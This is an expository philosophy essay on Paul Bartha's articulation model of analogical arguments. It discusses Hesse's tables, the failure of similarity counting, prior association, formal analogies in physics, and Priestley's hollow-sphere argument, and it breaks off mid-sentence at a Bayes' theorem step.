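# Bartha's articulation model of analogical arguments

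## Analogical arguments and why counting similarities fails to grade them

An argument by analogy points out that a less familiar case resembles a familiar one and concludes that it may share some further feature as well. Scientists, judges and people buying second-hand goods all reason this way. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also kill pain, and tests on animals and then on humans proved him right. The example comes from *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia. Many analogies fail. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* lists some that did, including the one between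 lines on Mars and canals on Earth. The philosophical problem is to say which of these arguments deserved attention before anyone knew whether their conclusions were true.

Bartha proposed the articulation model in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009, though he later cites it as 2010). On this model, a good analogical argument states a clear relationship in the familiar case, and it must be possible to generalize that relationship. He was reacting against the much older and more natural idea that an analogy is as strong as the resemblance behind it, and that we measure resemblance by counting similarities.

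### The two-column table

In its simplest form, an analogical argument has two premises: S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q. It concludes that T also has Q, or a similar feature Q*. Philosophers call S the source domain and T the target domain. A domain is a set of objects, their properties and relations, and the accepted statements about them. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, so analogical arguments need to be graded.

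The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, wrote analogical arguments as tables with one column for each domain. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest table, which compares the Earth and the moon to consider whether the moon has people. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. In the row for humans, the Earth's column lists them and the moon's has a question mark.

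In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) supposes that six things determine the value he puts on a used car: its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Someone selling a car might hear that a neighbour has just sold a similar one for £6,000.

| Part of the analogy | Source: the neighbour's car | Target: the seller's car |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | five years old | five years old |
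| Positive | a given make | the same make |
| Positive | 40,000 miles | 40,000 miles |
| Negative | no accidents | one accident, since repaired |
| Negative | no tow bar | tow bar |
| Neutral | engine in good condition | engine not yet inspected |
| Hypothetical | sold for £6,000 | would sell for about £6,000? |

Some of the names in the first column go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on analogy in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share. The negative analogy consists of the features known to hold in one domain and fail in the other. Here it includes the clean record, which only the neighbour's car has, and the tow bar, which only the seller's car has. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source whose counterparts in the target are not yet known to hold or fail. One of these, here the price, is the feature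 the argument is meant to establish in the target, and it is called the hypothetical analogy. Q stands for it in the source and Q* for its counterpart in the target.

Hesse also distinguished between horizontal and vertical relations in the table. Horizontal relations are similarities and differences between the two columns, such as the fact that both cars have done 40,000 miles. Vertical relations connect the features of one domain, which are listed in a single column. For example, high mileage lowers a car's price, while a tow bar hardly affects it.

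### The counting rule and the swans

Nearly everyone who has written on analogy has emphasized the horizontal relations. David Hume thought that any departure from similarity weakens the evidence proportionally. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. Logic textbooks still teach that an analogy gets stronger with more similarities and weaker with more differences.

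To test this idea, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states it as an explicit rule. Let n ≥ 1 be the number of features in the positive analogy, r the number of source features that the target lacks, and s the number of target features that the source lacks. Then, unless there are reasons to think otherwise, one may infer Q* with degree of support p > 0, where p rises with n and falls as r or s grows.

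The two cars have three matches and two mismatches, so the rule gives perhaps a moderate case for a price near £6,000. The rule works here only because whoever drew up the table had already used their knowledge of what affects car prices to leave out irrelevant similarities, such as the street where both cars are parked and the road map in both glove boxes.

Without that knowledge, the rule fails. The standard counterexample, from Achinstein's *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with", or has the same length as, among line segments. Both relations are reflexive (everything matches itself), symmetric (if one thing matches a second, the second matches the first) and transitive (if one thing matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third). The two domains therefore share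 at least three features. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so the counting rule gives some support, however slight, to the idea that congruent line segments gather in groups too.

It lends none. Any equivalence relation has these three properties, including "was born in the same year as", and they have nothing to do with why swans flock. Adjusting the formula for p won't help, because the correct value is zero and the rule requires a value above zero wherever there is a shared feature. A defender might invoke the escape clause about "reasons for thinking otherwise" and say that the irrelevance of the three properties is such a reason. This saves the rule but strips it of content, because the escape clause alone then separates the swans from the cars, and the rule doesn't specify what counts as a reason for thinking otherwise.

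Achinstein was objecting to philosophers who thought that a model of a scientific theory is just another theory with the same logical structure, and he wanted them to consider physical similarities as well. Bartha draws the broader lesson that a similarity matters only if it bears on the particular conclusion. Physical similarities can be irrelevant too, as they are between the two glove boxes.

Even among relevant features, the number of similarities is a poor guide to an analogy's strength, as English law shows. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed a duty of reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle and who had no opportunity to examine the contents beforehand. In 1941 a court extended the principle by analogy to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. But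 the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. That difference outweighed the similarities between the crane and lift cases, which both involved a faulty machine, a firm to blame and an injured person. Similarly, in Hesse's example, the moon's lack of an atmosphere would still rule out human life there even if someone found a dozen more likenesses to Earth besides its spherical shape.

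The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, improves on a plain count of similarities by giving most credit to matches between whole systems of connected relations and little to matches between isolated features. But it still measures horizontal fit, and a close fit can even count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so by analogy simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. Yet cold is an obstacle to life, so life on Mars now is less plausible than life then, despite the closer match.

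Differences can also help an argument, at least when there are several sources to compare. Keynes writes in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* that new instances are valuable only because each may introduce a new difference and so remove inessential resemblances. If a second neighbour gets £6,000 for a car of another colour, the seller learns that colour probably matters little.

Counting similarities also requires deciding what counts as one similarity. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because points attract the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and this fluid agrees with lightning in twelve particulars. The first four are giving light, the colour of the light, crooked direction and swift motion, which could be combined as "looks like a spark". Later items include rending bodies, destroying animals, melting metals and setting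 fire to inflammable substances. These could be combined as "does damage", or divided further, with a separate item for each metal tested. Nothing about lightning fixes the total at twelve, so under the counting rule the support for Franklin's prediction would vary with how he divided the list.

The arguer also chooses which similarities to list. When the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets may be inhabited, he observed that they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. These are the facts that an astronomer of his day could supply, but none of them concerns air, water or temperature, and counting the similarities does not reveal that gap. Later logicians disagreed about the argument. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, whereas Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little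 about the properties that might matter. Stebbing could cite the textbook guideline that a weaker conclusion makes an analogical argument more plausible, and Mill could cite the guideline that ignorance makes it less plausible, but the guidelines are not ranked.

### Hesse's causal condition

Hesse's remedy was to make the vertical relations part of the test. One of her three requirements for an acceptable analogical argument is a causal condition. The features of the source must stand in causal relations "in some acceptable scientific sense", and there must be no compelling prior reason to deny that causal relations of the same kind hold in the target. The swan argument fails this condition because the transitivity of "has the same colour as" does not cause anything to flock. The condition also explains why the atmosphere outweighs everything else in the table for the moon, since humans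 need air to live but do not need a spherical planet. Unlike the counting rule, it allows an argument to have many similarities in its favour and still have no force.

Bartha regards Hesse's causal condition as a step in the right direction, but one that excludes good arguments along with bad ones. The clearest example comes from mathematics. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area; by analogy, one may conjecture that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The connection in the source is a proof, since geometry has no causes. Hesse was writing about the natural sciences, so this example shows a limit to her theory's scope more than a mistake in it. Franklin's argument about lightning is a more serious problem for her theory. He knew of no causal connection between his twelve particulars and the attraction to points. He had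 only a strong correlation, but it was surely reasonable to call for an experiment because of it. One could reply that he must have suspected some common cause, but Hesse's condition requires causal knowledge of the source, which is more than a suspicion.

### What Bartha's book set out to do

*By Parallel Reasoning* keeps Hesse's table but widens the range of vertical relations that can support an argument. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, its first chapter argues for examining the dependence relations among properties instead of counting similarities. The book aims to formulate and justify standards for evaluating analogical arguments, chiefly in mathematics and science.

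That sets the book apart from most recent research on analogy, which is psychological or computational and studies how people retrieve a source from memory, match it with the target and carry information across. Researchers have found, for example, that people often fail to think of a relevant earlier case even when they demonstrably remember it, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* notes that others later disputed this and related findings. This research doesn't settle whether an analogy is any good, and Bartha points out that the same mental processes can produce both good and bad analogical arguments.

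Bartha wants a theory that supplies criteria for evaluating analogical arguments, explains what justifies them, and shows how analogies fit in with other evidence for a scientific theory. His criteria vary with the kind of vertical relation involved, and an argument can meet them and still have a false conclusion. He does not claim to offer a formula that decides every case, and he thinks the hope for a single, simple rule is probably futile.

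Bartha's model sets two general conditions for all analogical arguments. The first, prior association, requires the arguer to state a clear connection, within the source, between the features it shares with the target and the further feature that the argument projects onto the target. The second, potential for generalization, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

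## Prior association: stating the connection in the source

Prior association is a condition on the source domain alone. Before examining the target, the arguer has to say how feature Q depends on other features of the source, or at least regularly occurs with them. The car seller, for instance, needs some explanation of why the neighbour's car sold for £6,000.

### Bartha's wordings

Bartha has worded the requirement in more than one way. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he requires a "clear connection" between the positive analogy and the hypothetical analogy. In his 2020 paper, he asks for "a clearly articulated causal, logical or explanatory relationship in the source domain".

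The encyclopedia wording, read strictly, is too narrow because it connects Q only with features that the source and target are known to share, leaving out any that the target lacks. When we compare the Earth with the moon, for example, the atmosphere is the decisive feature, but it is not part of the positive analogy. In the 2020 paper, the prior association instead connects Q with other features of the source, whether the target has counterparts to them, lacks them or has yet to be examined. The arguer can therefore state the connection without knowing anything about the target.

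The three adjectives in the 2020 wording, "causal, logical or explanatory", also need to be read loosely, because they are probably examples. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bartha accepts predictive, explanatory, functional and statistical relations. A strict reading would exclude plain correlation, which was all that Franklin had.

### How the connection sorts the features

The rectangle example shows how a stated connection identifies the features that matter. If a rectangle has sides x and y and a fixed perimeter, then x + y = c for some constant c, and the area is x(c − x). The slope of the area is c − 2x, which is positive when x is below c/2 and negative when x is above it. The area is therefore greatest when x = y = c/2, which makes the rectangle a square.

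According to Bartha, this proof relies on the formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is constant, and, in the last step, a rule of calculus called the First Derivative Test. We should look for counterparts of these features in boxes. Rectangles also have equal diagonals and can tile a floor, but the proof uses neither fact, so it doesn't matter whether boxes have similar properties.

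In Bartha's terms, a critical factor is a feature that plays an essential part in the prior association. A secondary factor is a relevant feature of the source whose absence from the target weakens the argument without defeating it. Suppose the car seller says that cars of this make sell for about £6,000 at five years old and 40,000 miles, provided the engine is sound. Make, age, mileage and engine condition are critical factors. Colour is a secondary factor if an unpopular colour slightly lowers the price, and the street where the cars are parked is neither critical nor secondary.

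The same feature can be critical to one argument and irrelevant to another. If the seller wanted to know whether the car could pull a caravan, the tow bar would be critical and the colour would not matter. Hesse's theory does not allow for this. Besides her causal condition, she required that the target not be known to lack any "essential" property of the source. On her view, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bartha objects that she applied this test to the comparison as a whole. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that one might call essential, and whether a difference is a problem depends on what the arguer wants to infer.

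The critical factors also depend on how the arguer states the connection. The result about rectangles follows without calculus from the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². Since x + y is fixed, the area is greatest when x − y is zero. An arguer who offers this proof doesn't need a counterpart to the First Derivative Test, but does need a replacement for the identity that works for three edges. So two people can argue from the same source to the same conclusion and have different critical factors. For this reason, Bartha identifies the prior association in a mathematical analogy with a specific proof, not just the theorem.

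Sorting the factors is less exact outside mathematics. Kenny Easwaran, in his review of Bartha's book, writes that some of the rules for separating critical from secondary factors seem ad hoc, and that leaving part of the evaluation to "good judgment" comes close to giving up on having a model at all. Bartha accepts part of this criticism. He describes his models for finding critical factors as provisional and imprecise, so context has to help. The requirement still commits the arguer to a list of factors that other people can dispute one by one.

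### The advocate and the critic

An arguer could always explain a connection further, so Bartha needs a way to decide when the explanation is sufficient. He imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The advocate has to say enough to satisfy this critic, and how much that is varies with the setting. The critic asks how Q is connected with the rest of the source, but does not demand a philosophical theory of causation before listening to a causal claim. Bartha himself takes certain accounts of causation and explanation for granted.

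Stating the connection also helps with the problem of selective lists, where an advocate stresses similarities and a critic stresses differences. Without a stated connection, they can trade examples indefinitely. Once the advocate states the connection, a critic who points out a difference has to explain how it bears on that connection.

In the *Topics*, Aristotle recommended arguments from likeness for a similar conversation, one with a sceptical opponent, because the opponent need not first agree to a universal generalization. Bartha's advocate doesn't need one either, and can support a claim about the cube with a proof about rectangles, without having a theorem that covers shapes in any number of dimensions.

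The demands a critic may reasonably make depend on the kind of connection. With a proof, the critic can ask for every step, because a skipped step may conceal a critical assumption. For example, an advocate who says only that symmetrical shapes enclose the most space has not said what boxes would need to share with rectangles.

Nobody can meet that standard for a causal claim. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that might alter a drug's effects, and they would never start if they had to list them all first. A critic can fairly ask what the cause is, what it produces, and which conditions are known to help or hinder it. Requiring a complete mechanism would rule out arguments like Schaumann's about meperidine, which a theory of analogy ought to explain.

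A correlation requires less explanation but more instances, because a single instance cannot establish one. Franklin's advocate has to show that the features occur together regularly enough to make coincidence unlikely, and can cite the sparks that Franklin and others produced repeatedly in the laboratory.

### Reid's argument for life on other planets

Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets lists their similarities to Earth (orbit, sunlight, rotation and moons) but does not state how any of these is connected with life. He gives no causal account, and he cannot establish a correlation from Earth alone, the only inhabited planet he knew of. As it stands, the argument does not satisfy prior association.

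Reid's argument lacks a statement about the Earth that he knew enough to supply. In 1785 he could have said that living things need water and that animals need air. Mill, however, seems to have blamed ignorance for the argument's weakness.

An advocate can repair the argument by naming conditions for life on Earth and saying how each is connected with it. One possible repair looks like this:

| Feature of the Earth | Connection with life | Role in the argument |
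|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | all known organisms need it | critical |
| Atmosphere | supplies gases that organisms use and helps to keep surface water liquid | critical for life on the surface |
| Warmth | most organisms grow poorly in severe cold | secondary |
| Sunlight | feeds plants and, through them, most animals | critical for plants, secondary for microbes |
| A large moon | raises tides, which may have helped life to begin | critical if life could begin only in tide pools |

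Two of Reid's own similarities, sunlight and moons, are still in the table, but each now has a reason for being there. He could also have kept rotation by saying that it spreads heat and light around the planet.

The repaired argument is sensitive to evidence that doesn't affect Reid's list. Mars, the planet that later discussions usually take as the target, has no lasting bodies of liquid water on its surface and only a thin atmosphere, and both facts badly weaken the repaired argument. As Easwaran recounts, the analogy recovered when scientists found that Mars had water and an atmosphere several billion years ago. However, this finding mainly supports the conclusion that Mars once had life.

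A critic might once have insisted that warmth was critical for life, until biologists found the Antarctic microbes. Although that discovery was about Earth rather than Mars, it changed what an advocate could truthfully say about the conditions for life in the source, so the table lists warmth as only secondary.

The tides are the most interesting case, because they turn one of Reid's similarities into a difference. Some scientists conjecture that life on Earth began in the special chemical conditions of tide pools. Mars has two moons, but they are too small to have produced tides like the Earth's. If the advocate says that moons matter because of tides, the relevant feature becomes having tides like the Earth's, which Mars lacks. Easwaran says only that this may be a critical disanalogy. That caution is justified, because the tide-pool hypothesis is unproven and the sun also raises tides,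 though weaker ones. The hypothesis also concerns how life begins, so it would not count against microbes that reached Mars from somewhere else.

Easwaran also claims that questions raised by the analogy often guided later research on Mars. He doesn't name any astronomer who took a question from Reid, and anyone curious about life on Mars would have had reason to look for water even without Reid's analogy. It's easier to defend the weaker claim that researchers can use a list of critical factors to see which discoveries would matter. They could not have used Reid's original list this way.

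### Purely formal analogies in physics

Stating a physical connection improved Reid's argument, but some successful arguments in physics seem to have had none to state. They relied on formal analogies, in which two theories share a mathematical structure. For example, in Ohm's law, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and in Poiseuille's law, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. Voltage and pressure are formally similar because they occupy corresponding positions in the two equations.

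Bartha has no objection to formal similarity, and in mathematics it is all he requires. For the empirical sciences he adds the Requirement of Physical Analogy. An analogical argument may consist of several component analogies, and in at least one of them the relevant similarities must have known physical significance. His main reason is that a scientific analogy should offer the prospect of a common physical theory, or of showing that two phenomena are really the same, and shared mathematics alone does not offer this.

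The philosopher Mark Steiner argued that many of the analogies that shaped early twentieth-century physics had no known physical basis when physicists proposed them. He called these analogies "Pythagorean", after the ancient school associated with number mysticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one of his examples, Erwin Schrödinger's guess at the relativistic wave equation.

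In its textbook form, the reasoning begins with the energy of a slow-moving free particle, E = p²/2m, where p is momentum and m is mass. Replace E with the operator iħ ∂/∂t and p with −iħ ∂/∂x, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and let both sides act on a wave function ψ. The result is Schrödinger's equation for a free particle:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x²

Special relativity has a different energy formula, E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, where c is the speed of light. The same replacements turn it into a relativistic wave equation:

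−ħ² ∂²ψ/∂t² = −ħ²c² ∂²ψ/∂x² + m²c⁴ψ

A substitution that worked on one formula was simply carried over to another. Steiner was puzzled that such reasoning could succeed, or even seem plausible.

Bartha replies that we can break Steiner's examples into two or more steps and show that at least one has a physical basis. We can divide the wave equation this way. For a wave with angular frequency ω and wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength), the replacements give E = ħω and p = ħk. These relations were already part of the physics of light, and Louis de Broglie had extended them to matter. The replacements therefore had physical content before anyone applied them to the relativistic formula.

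This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing physical was involved, but it's less clear that it explains the success. Bartha requires only one physical component, and a critic could say that the formal component accounts for most of the success. The philosopher Michael Liston suggested that physicists may rely on Pythagorean analogies because similar strategies have worked before. In effect, this replaces the missing physical connection with a correlation between a style of reasoning and its success. Bartha objects that nobody has said which strategies count as similar, and without that there is no correlation to state.

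A harder case for Bartha's model is Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut's 1974 transfer of a mathematical technique from magnets to particles. In *The development of renormalization group methods for particle physics* (2018), the philosopher of physics Doreen Fraser examines how they made this transfer. She analyses the same case with Bartha's model in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics* (2022).

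The source is the Ising model of a magnet, which assigns a spin to each atom on a grid. At a critical temperature, iron becomes able to magnetize without an external field. The target is a quantum field theory, in which physicists describe particles with a field that extends through space and time. Both problems involve infinitely many variables, which makes quantities that physicists need to calculate come out infinite. Renormalization is the technique for extracting usable predictions anyway. Wilson and Kogut wanted a version that applied more widely and had a sounder motivation.

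Wilson and Kogut began by putting the quantum field on a grid too, so that it resembled the magnet's field of spins. In the magnet, a correlation function measures how closely the spins at two points are related. The corresponding quantity in the field theory is the propagator, which gives, very roughly, the probability that a particle travels from one point to another. Wilson and Kogut matched the spins with the field values and replaced the time t with −it, where i is the square root of −1. After these changes, the correlation function and the propagator are equal up to a constant factor.

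They could then reuse the steps that worked for the magnet, which were to approach the critical temperature, where the spins become correlated over unlimited distances, and to repeatedly apply a renormalization group transformation, which redescribes the system at larger and larger distances. In the field theory, the corresponding steps are to shrink the grid spacing towards zero and rescale the energy. If this succeeds, it yields a theory with finite propagators and no grid.

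Fraser argues that the correspondence is formal throughout. Space in the magnet corresponds to space and time together in the field theory, and causal relations in the magnet do not map onto causal relations in the field. Priestley's eighteenth-century analogy between gravity and static electricity also had a strong mathematical component, but gravity and electrical attraction were both forces, and both were thought to act at a distance. Wilson and Kogut had no comparable physical similarity to rely on. In the encyclopedia entry, Bartha himself describes Fraser's case as a counterexample that supports Steiner's position.

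The case is consistent with prior association, since Wilson and Kogut could state the connection in the source in full. It was a mathematical derivation leading from one description of the magnet to another, and Bartha's list already included "logical" relationships. But the case contradicts his extra requirement that something in the analogy be physical. Fraser therefore keeps the articulation model and adds an "applied mathematics" type of argument to it. In this type, the conclusion is that a certain model, together with the procedure for constructing it, deserves to be taken seriously. Whether the model is true of any particular particle is not part of the conclusion, so only mathematical similarities are relevant to it.

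One could object that the two systems are still physically similar if we describe them abstractly enough. Spins and quantum fields are both physical fields, for instance, and distance and energy are both physical scales. In *Analogies in theoretical physics*, the physicist Jona-Lasinio (2010) writes that physical and mathematical analogies often interact in ways that are not obvious, which suggests that the two may be hard to separate in practice. Fraser answers that the abstract similarities exist but the argument doesn't need them. Renormalization group methods have since spread to fields such as economics, where a shared physical idea of scale is unlikely, so what all these applications share is probably mathematical.

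She also limits what such an analogy can support. Wilson and Kogut's procedure may fail for their own example in the realistic case of four dimensions of space and time. Even where the procedure works, the analogy with magnets gives no reason to think that the resulting model describes a given system. To infer a physical fact about the target, an arguer still needs a physical connection in the source.

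## Predictive and explanatory associations

Bartha classifies analogical arguments by how the features of the source depend on one another. Let P be the known similarities between source and target, and Q the further feature that the argument projects onto the target. In some arguments P accounts for Q, and in others Q accounts for P.

The car seller can argue in either direction. The neighbour's car sold for £6,000 because of its age, make and mileage, so a car similar in those respects should sell for about as much. Here the known similarities account for the price. Suppose instead that both cars are slow to start on cold mornings, and that a mechanic has traced the problem in the neighbour's car to an old battery. The seller may suspect an old battery too. Here the known similarity is a symptom, and the projected feature is its cause.

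Bartha recognizes four kinds of association:

| Association | Dependence in the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | P brings about or entails Q | a drug blocks certain receptors, which slows the heart |
| Explanatory | Q brings about or entails P | an old battery makes a car slow to start |
| Functional | P and Q each depend on the other | a tool has a certain shape because of its use, and the shape makes the use possible |
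| Correlative | P and Q regularly occur together, with no known dependence | Franklin's twelve particulars and the attraction to points |

Predictive and explanatory associations each have a logical form, in which one statement entails another, and a causal form, in which one event or condition brings about another. Functional and correlative associations have only one form each, so Easwaran counts six types. *The Material Theory of Induction* calls the causal form "inductive", because inferring the effect from the cause usually carries some risk of error.

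The direction of dependence affects what a critic can reasonably ask. Bartha makes this point by comparing two arguments. The one about rectangles and boxes extends an entailment from one domain to another, while Joseph Priestley's argument about electricity starts from similar effects and proposes similar hypotheses to explain them. Bartha expects such different arguments to need different guidelines. In the car examples, a critic of the price argument looks for something that would change the price despite the similarities, such as the accident, while a critic of the battery argument looks for symptoms of an old battery that the seller's car doesn't have, such as dim headlights.

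### Causes that promote and causes that prevent

The argument about rectangles has a logical predictive association, since the premises of the proof entail the result. Easwaran's review of Bartha gives beta-blockers as an example of the causal form. Adrenaline makes the heart beat faster by attaching to receptor molecules on the surface of heart cells. Beta-blockers occupy these receptors, so adrenaline has less effect and the heart slows down. Suppose pharmacologists have established this in animals but have not yet given the drugs to people. They know adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so they infer that beta-blockers would slow it too.

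In a causal prediction, the natural candidates for critical factors are the causes without which, on the advocate's account, the effect would not have occurred. The animals' hearts would not have slowed if they had lacked receptors for adrenaline, if the drug had never reached the heart, or if it had not fitted the receptors. The pharmacologists know that human hearts have such receptors and respond to adrenaline. They don't yet know whether the human liver will destroy the drug before it reaches the heart, or how well the drug fits the human receptor, so these are the things to test next. A mouse's heart beats several hundred times a minute, far faster than a human's, but the advocate's account of why the drug works does not depend on the starting rate. The difference is therefore at most secondary, though it may affect how much the heart slows.

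This way of finding critical factors needs care when an effect has more causes than were necessary to produce it. Suppose the animals had also received a sedative strong enough to slow the heart by itself. Their hearts would have slowed with either drug alone, so neither drug would count as critical, even though the effect required at least one of them. The advocate could treat "at least one of the two drugs" as a single critical factor, but repeating the experiment without the sedative would be better.

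Causal predictions are also open to a criticism that mathematical ones escape. Once the premises of a proof hold, no further fact can stop the conclusion from being true. But a drug can block the right receptors and still fail to slow the heart, because something else is speeding it up. According to *The Material Theory of Induction*, Bartha's discussion of these predictions therefore includes counteracting causes among five things that determine how plausible the conclusion is. For beta-blockers, the five come down to the following questions:

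- How reliably do the drugs slow the heart in the animals tested?
- How much of the mechanism do humans share with those animals?
- Do the drugs also work in other species?
- Is there a species, perhaps one closer to humans, in which they fail?
- Does anything in the human body counteract them?

Psychologists often draw causal knowledge as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects, which they call a causal model. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), who apply these models to analogy, distinguish generative causes, which promote an effect, from preventive causes, which hinder it. If the source has a generative cause of Q, it helps the argument for the target to have it too. With a preventive cause, the value of the similarity is reversed:

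| | Target has the preventive cause | Target lacks the preventive cause |
|---|---|---|
| Source has it, and Q occurred anyway | no gain from the similarity | the difference strengthens the argument |
| Source lacks it | the difference weakens or defeats the argument | no obstacle from this cause |

The comparison of Mars with Antarctica belongs in the top row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this example from a 1993 work by the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. The microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes have liquid water under the ice, which promotes life, and survive despite the cold, which hinders it. Ancient Mars was warmer, which strengthens the argument by removing an obstacle these microbes had to overcome.

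Choosing a cold place as the source makes sense if the target is present-day Mars and the critic's objection is that Mars is too cold. Life is far more abundant in a warm pond, but the pond shows only that life can exist where it is warm, while the Antarctic lakes show that life can exist despite the cold. So when the source is fixed, a target without the preventive cause is better, but when the target is fixed and has the preventive cause, a source that has it too is better. Always treating similarity as a strength gives the wrong result in the first comparison, and always treating shared obstacles as a weakness would give the wrong result in the second.

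How much the lakes support the analogy also depends on how cold they are. The Antarctic valleys with ice-covered lakes average roughly −20 °C, while Mars averages about −60 °C. The lakes show that cold does not always rule out life, but a critic can still say that the much greater cold on Mars might. The advocate would then have to find microbes in a colder place or find warmer places on Mars.

### Reasoning from effects to causes

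In an explanatory argument, the known similarity is the thing that needs explaining. Bartha gives the following pattern, where P* is the counterpart of P in the target:

1. Q explains P in the source.
2. Q*, if true, would explain P* in the target.
3. Therefore, Q* is plausible.

The battery argument fits this pattern. An old battery explains why the neighbour's car is slow to start and would explain the same symptom in the seller's car, so the seller has reason to test that car's battery.

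Bartha distinguishes this pattern from inference to the best explanation, a similar form of reasoning in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. His pattern concludes only that Q* is a plausible hypothesis, without assuming that Q* is the best explanation of P*, so two competing explanations can both be plausible. If another neighbour's car was slow to start because of a worn starter motor, the seller has reason to check the starter motor as well as the battery. Inference to the best explanation would require choosing between the two explanations. The analogies show which parts to test, and the seller might choose later, after testing both.

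A rival explanation does not defeat an explanatory analogy, but a missing effect is more serious. If the source hypothesis explains several things and one of them is known to be absent from the target, then Q* would lead us to expect something that did not happen. In the logical form, this refutes Q*, since a statement that entails a falsehood is false. In the causal form, an advocate of the analogy may be able to explain the missing effect by a preventive cause. For example, the headlights of a car with an old battery should be dim when the engine is off, but they may look bright if the owner has just driven for an hour and recharged the battery.

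### Priestley and the hollow sphere

The standard example of an explanatory analogy in its logical form comes from the English chemist Priestley. In the 1760s he suggested that the force between electric charges follows an inverse-square law, so that doubling the distance divides the force by four. His evidence was that there is no electric force inside a hollow charged sphere. He compared this with gravity, which was already known to follow an inverse-square law and also vanishes inside a hollow sphere of uniform density.

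The connection in the source is geometric. A very narrow double cone with its tip at any point inside the sphere other than the centre opens in two opposite directions and marks out a small patch of the sphere at each end. If one patch is three times as far from the point as the other, it is three times as wide in each direction, so it has nine times the area and mass. The tilt of the patches does not affect this comparison, because a straight line through a sphere meets the surface at the same angle at both ends.

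Under an inverse-square law, each gram of the far patch pulls one-ninth as hard as a gram of the near patch. The far patch has nine times as many grams, so the two patches pull equally hard. They pull in opposite directions, so their forces cancel. We can divide the whole sphere into pairs like this one, so the total force at the point is zero.

To see what happens under other laws, let the distances to the two patches be r₁ and r₂, and suppose that the force is proportional to 1/rⁿ. The masses of the patches are in the ratio r₁²/r₂², so the ratio of their pulls is

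F₁/F₂ = (r₁²/r₂²) × (r₂ⁿ/r₁ⁿ) = (r₁/r₂)²⁻ⁿ

If the distances differ, this ratio equals 1 only when n = 2. In the example, the far patch pulls a third as hard as the near patch when n = 3, and three times as hard when n = 1. These imbalances cannot cancel out over the whole sphere, because the nearer patch in every unequal pair lies on the side of the point that faces away from the centre. There is therefore a net force everywhere inside the sphere except at the exact centre, pointing away from the centre if n is greater than 2 and towards it if n is less than 2.

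The derivation depends on only some features of gravity: the exponent, the uniform spread of mass over a sphere, and that forces from different patches add up and each act along the line to their patch. It doesn't matter that gravity always attracts while electric charges can also repel, because two opposite pushes cancel just as well as two opposite pulls. It also doesn't matter that gravity acts on all objects and electric force only on some.

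In Bartha's pattern, Q is the inverse-square law for gravity, and Q* is the inverse-square law for electric force. P is the absence of gravitational force inside the hollow sphere, and P* is the corresponding fact about electricity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that many other hypotheses about electric attraction were compatible with what people knew at the time, and that Priestley's argument, if successful, made the inverse-square hypothesis worth taking seriously. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's direct measurements in the 1780s supported the hypothesis.

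The analogy with gravity gave Priestley a reason to consider laws in which electric force is proportional to some power of the distance. Once the law is assumed to have this form, the absence of force inside the sphere settles the exponent without any mention of gravity, because only n = 2 gives zero force there. But Priestley's evidence did not establish that the law has this form. For example, the metal might have screened its interior from electric influence, whatever the law of force. Gravity was a known case in which a force did depend on a power of distance and the same absence of force resulted.

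### Easwaran's objection to the entailment requirement

For explanatory arguments like Priestley's, Bartha requires the arguer to know that Q* would entail P*. This is one of the rules that seem ad hoc to Easwaran. In a mathematical prediction, Bartha can't require the arguer to know that P* entails Q*, because an arguer who knew this wouldn't need an analogy. Easwaran finds it strange that knowing the entailment from Q* to P* should be crucial in the explanatory case.

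There is good reason to impose the requirement only in the explanatory case. Even if we know P* and that Q* entails P*, we cannot deduce Q*, because other hypotheses may entail P* too, so the analogy is still useful. Priestley, for example, could know that an inverse-square law would remove the force inside the sphere and still have no proof of the law. In the predictive case, the corresponding requirement would make the analogy unnecessary, because if we know P* and that P* entails Q*, we can deduce Q*.

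A little probability theory makes the same point. When Q* entails P*, Bayes' theorem gives

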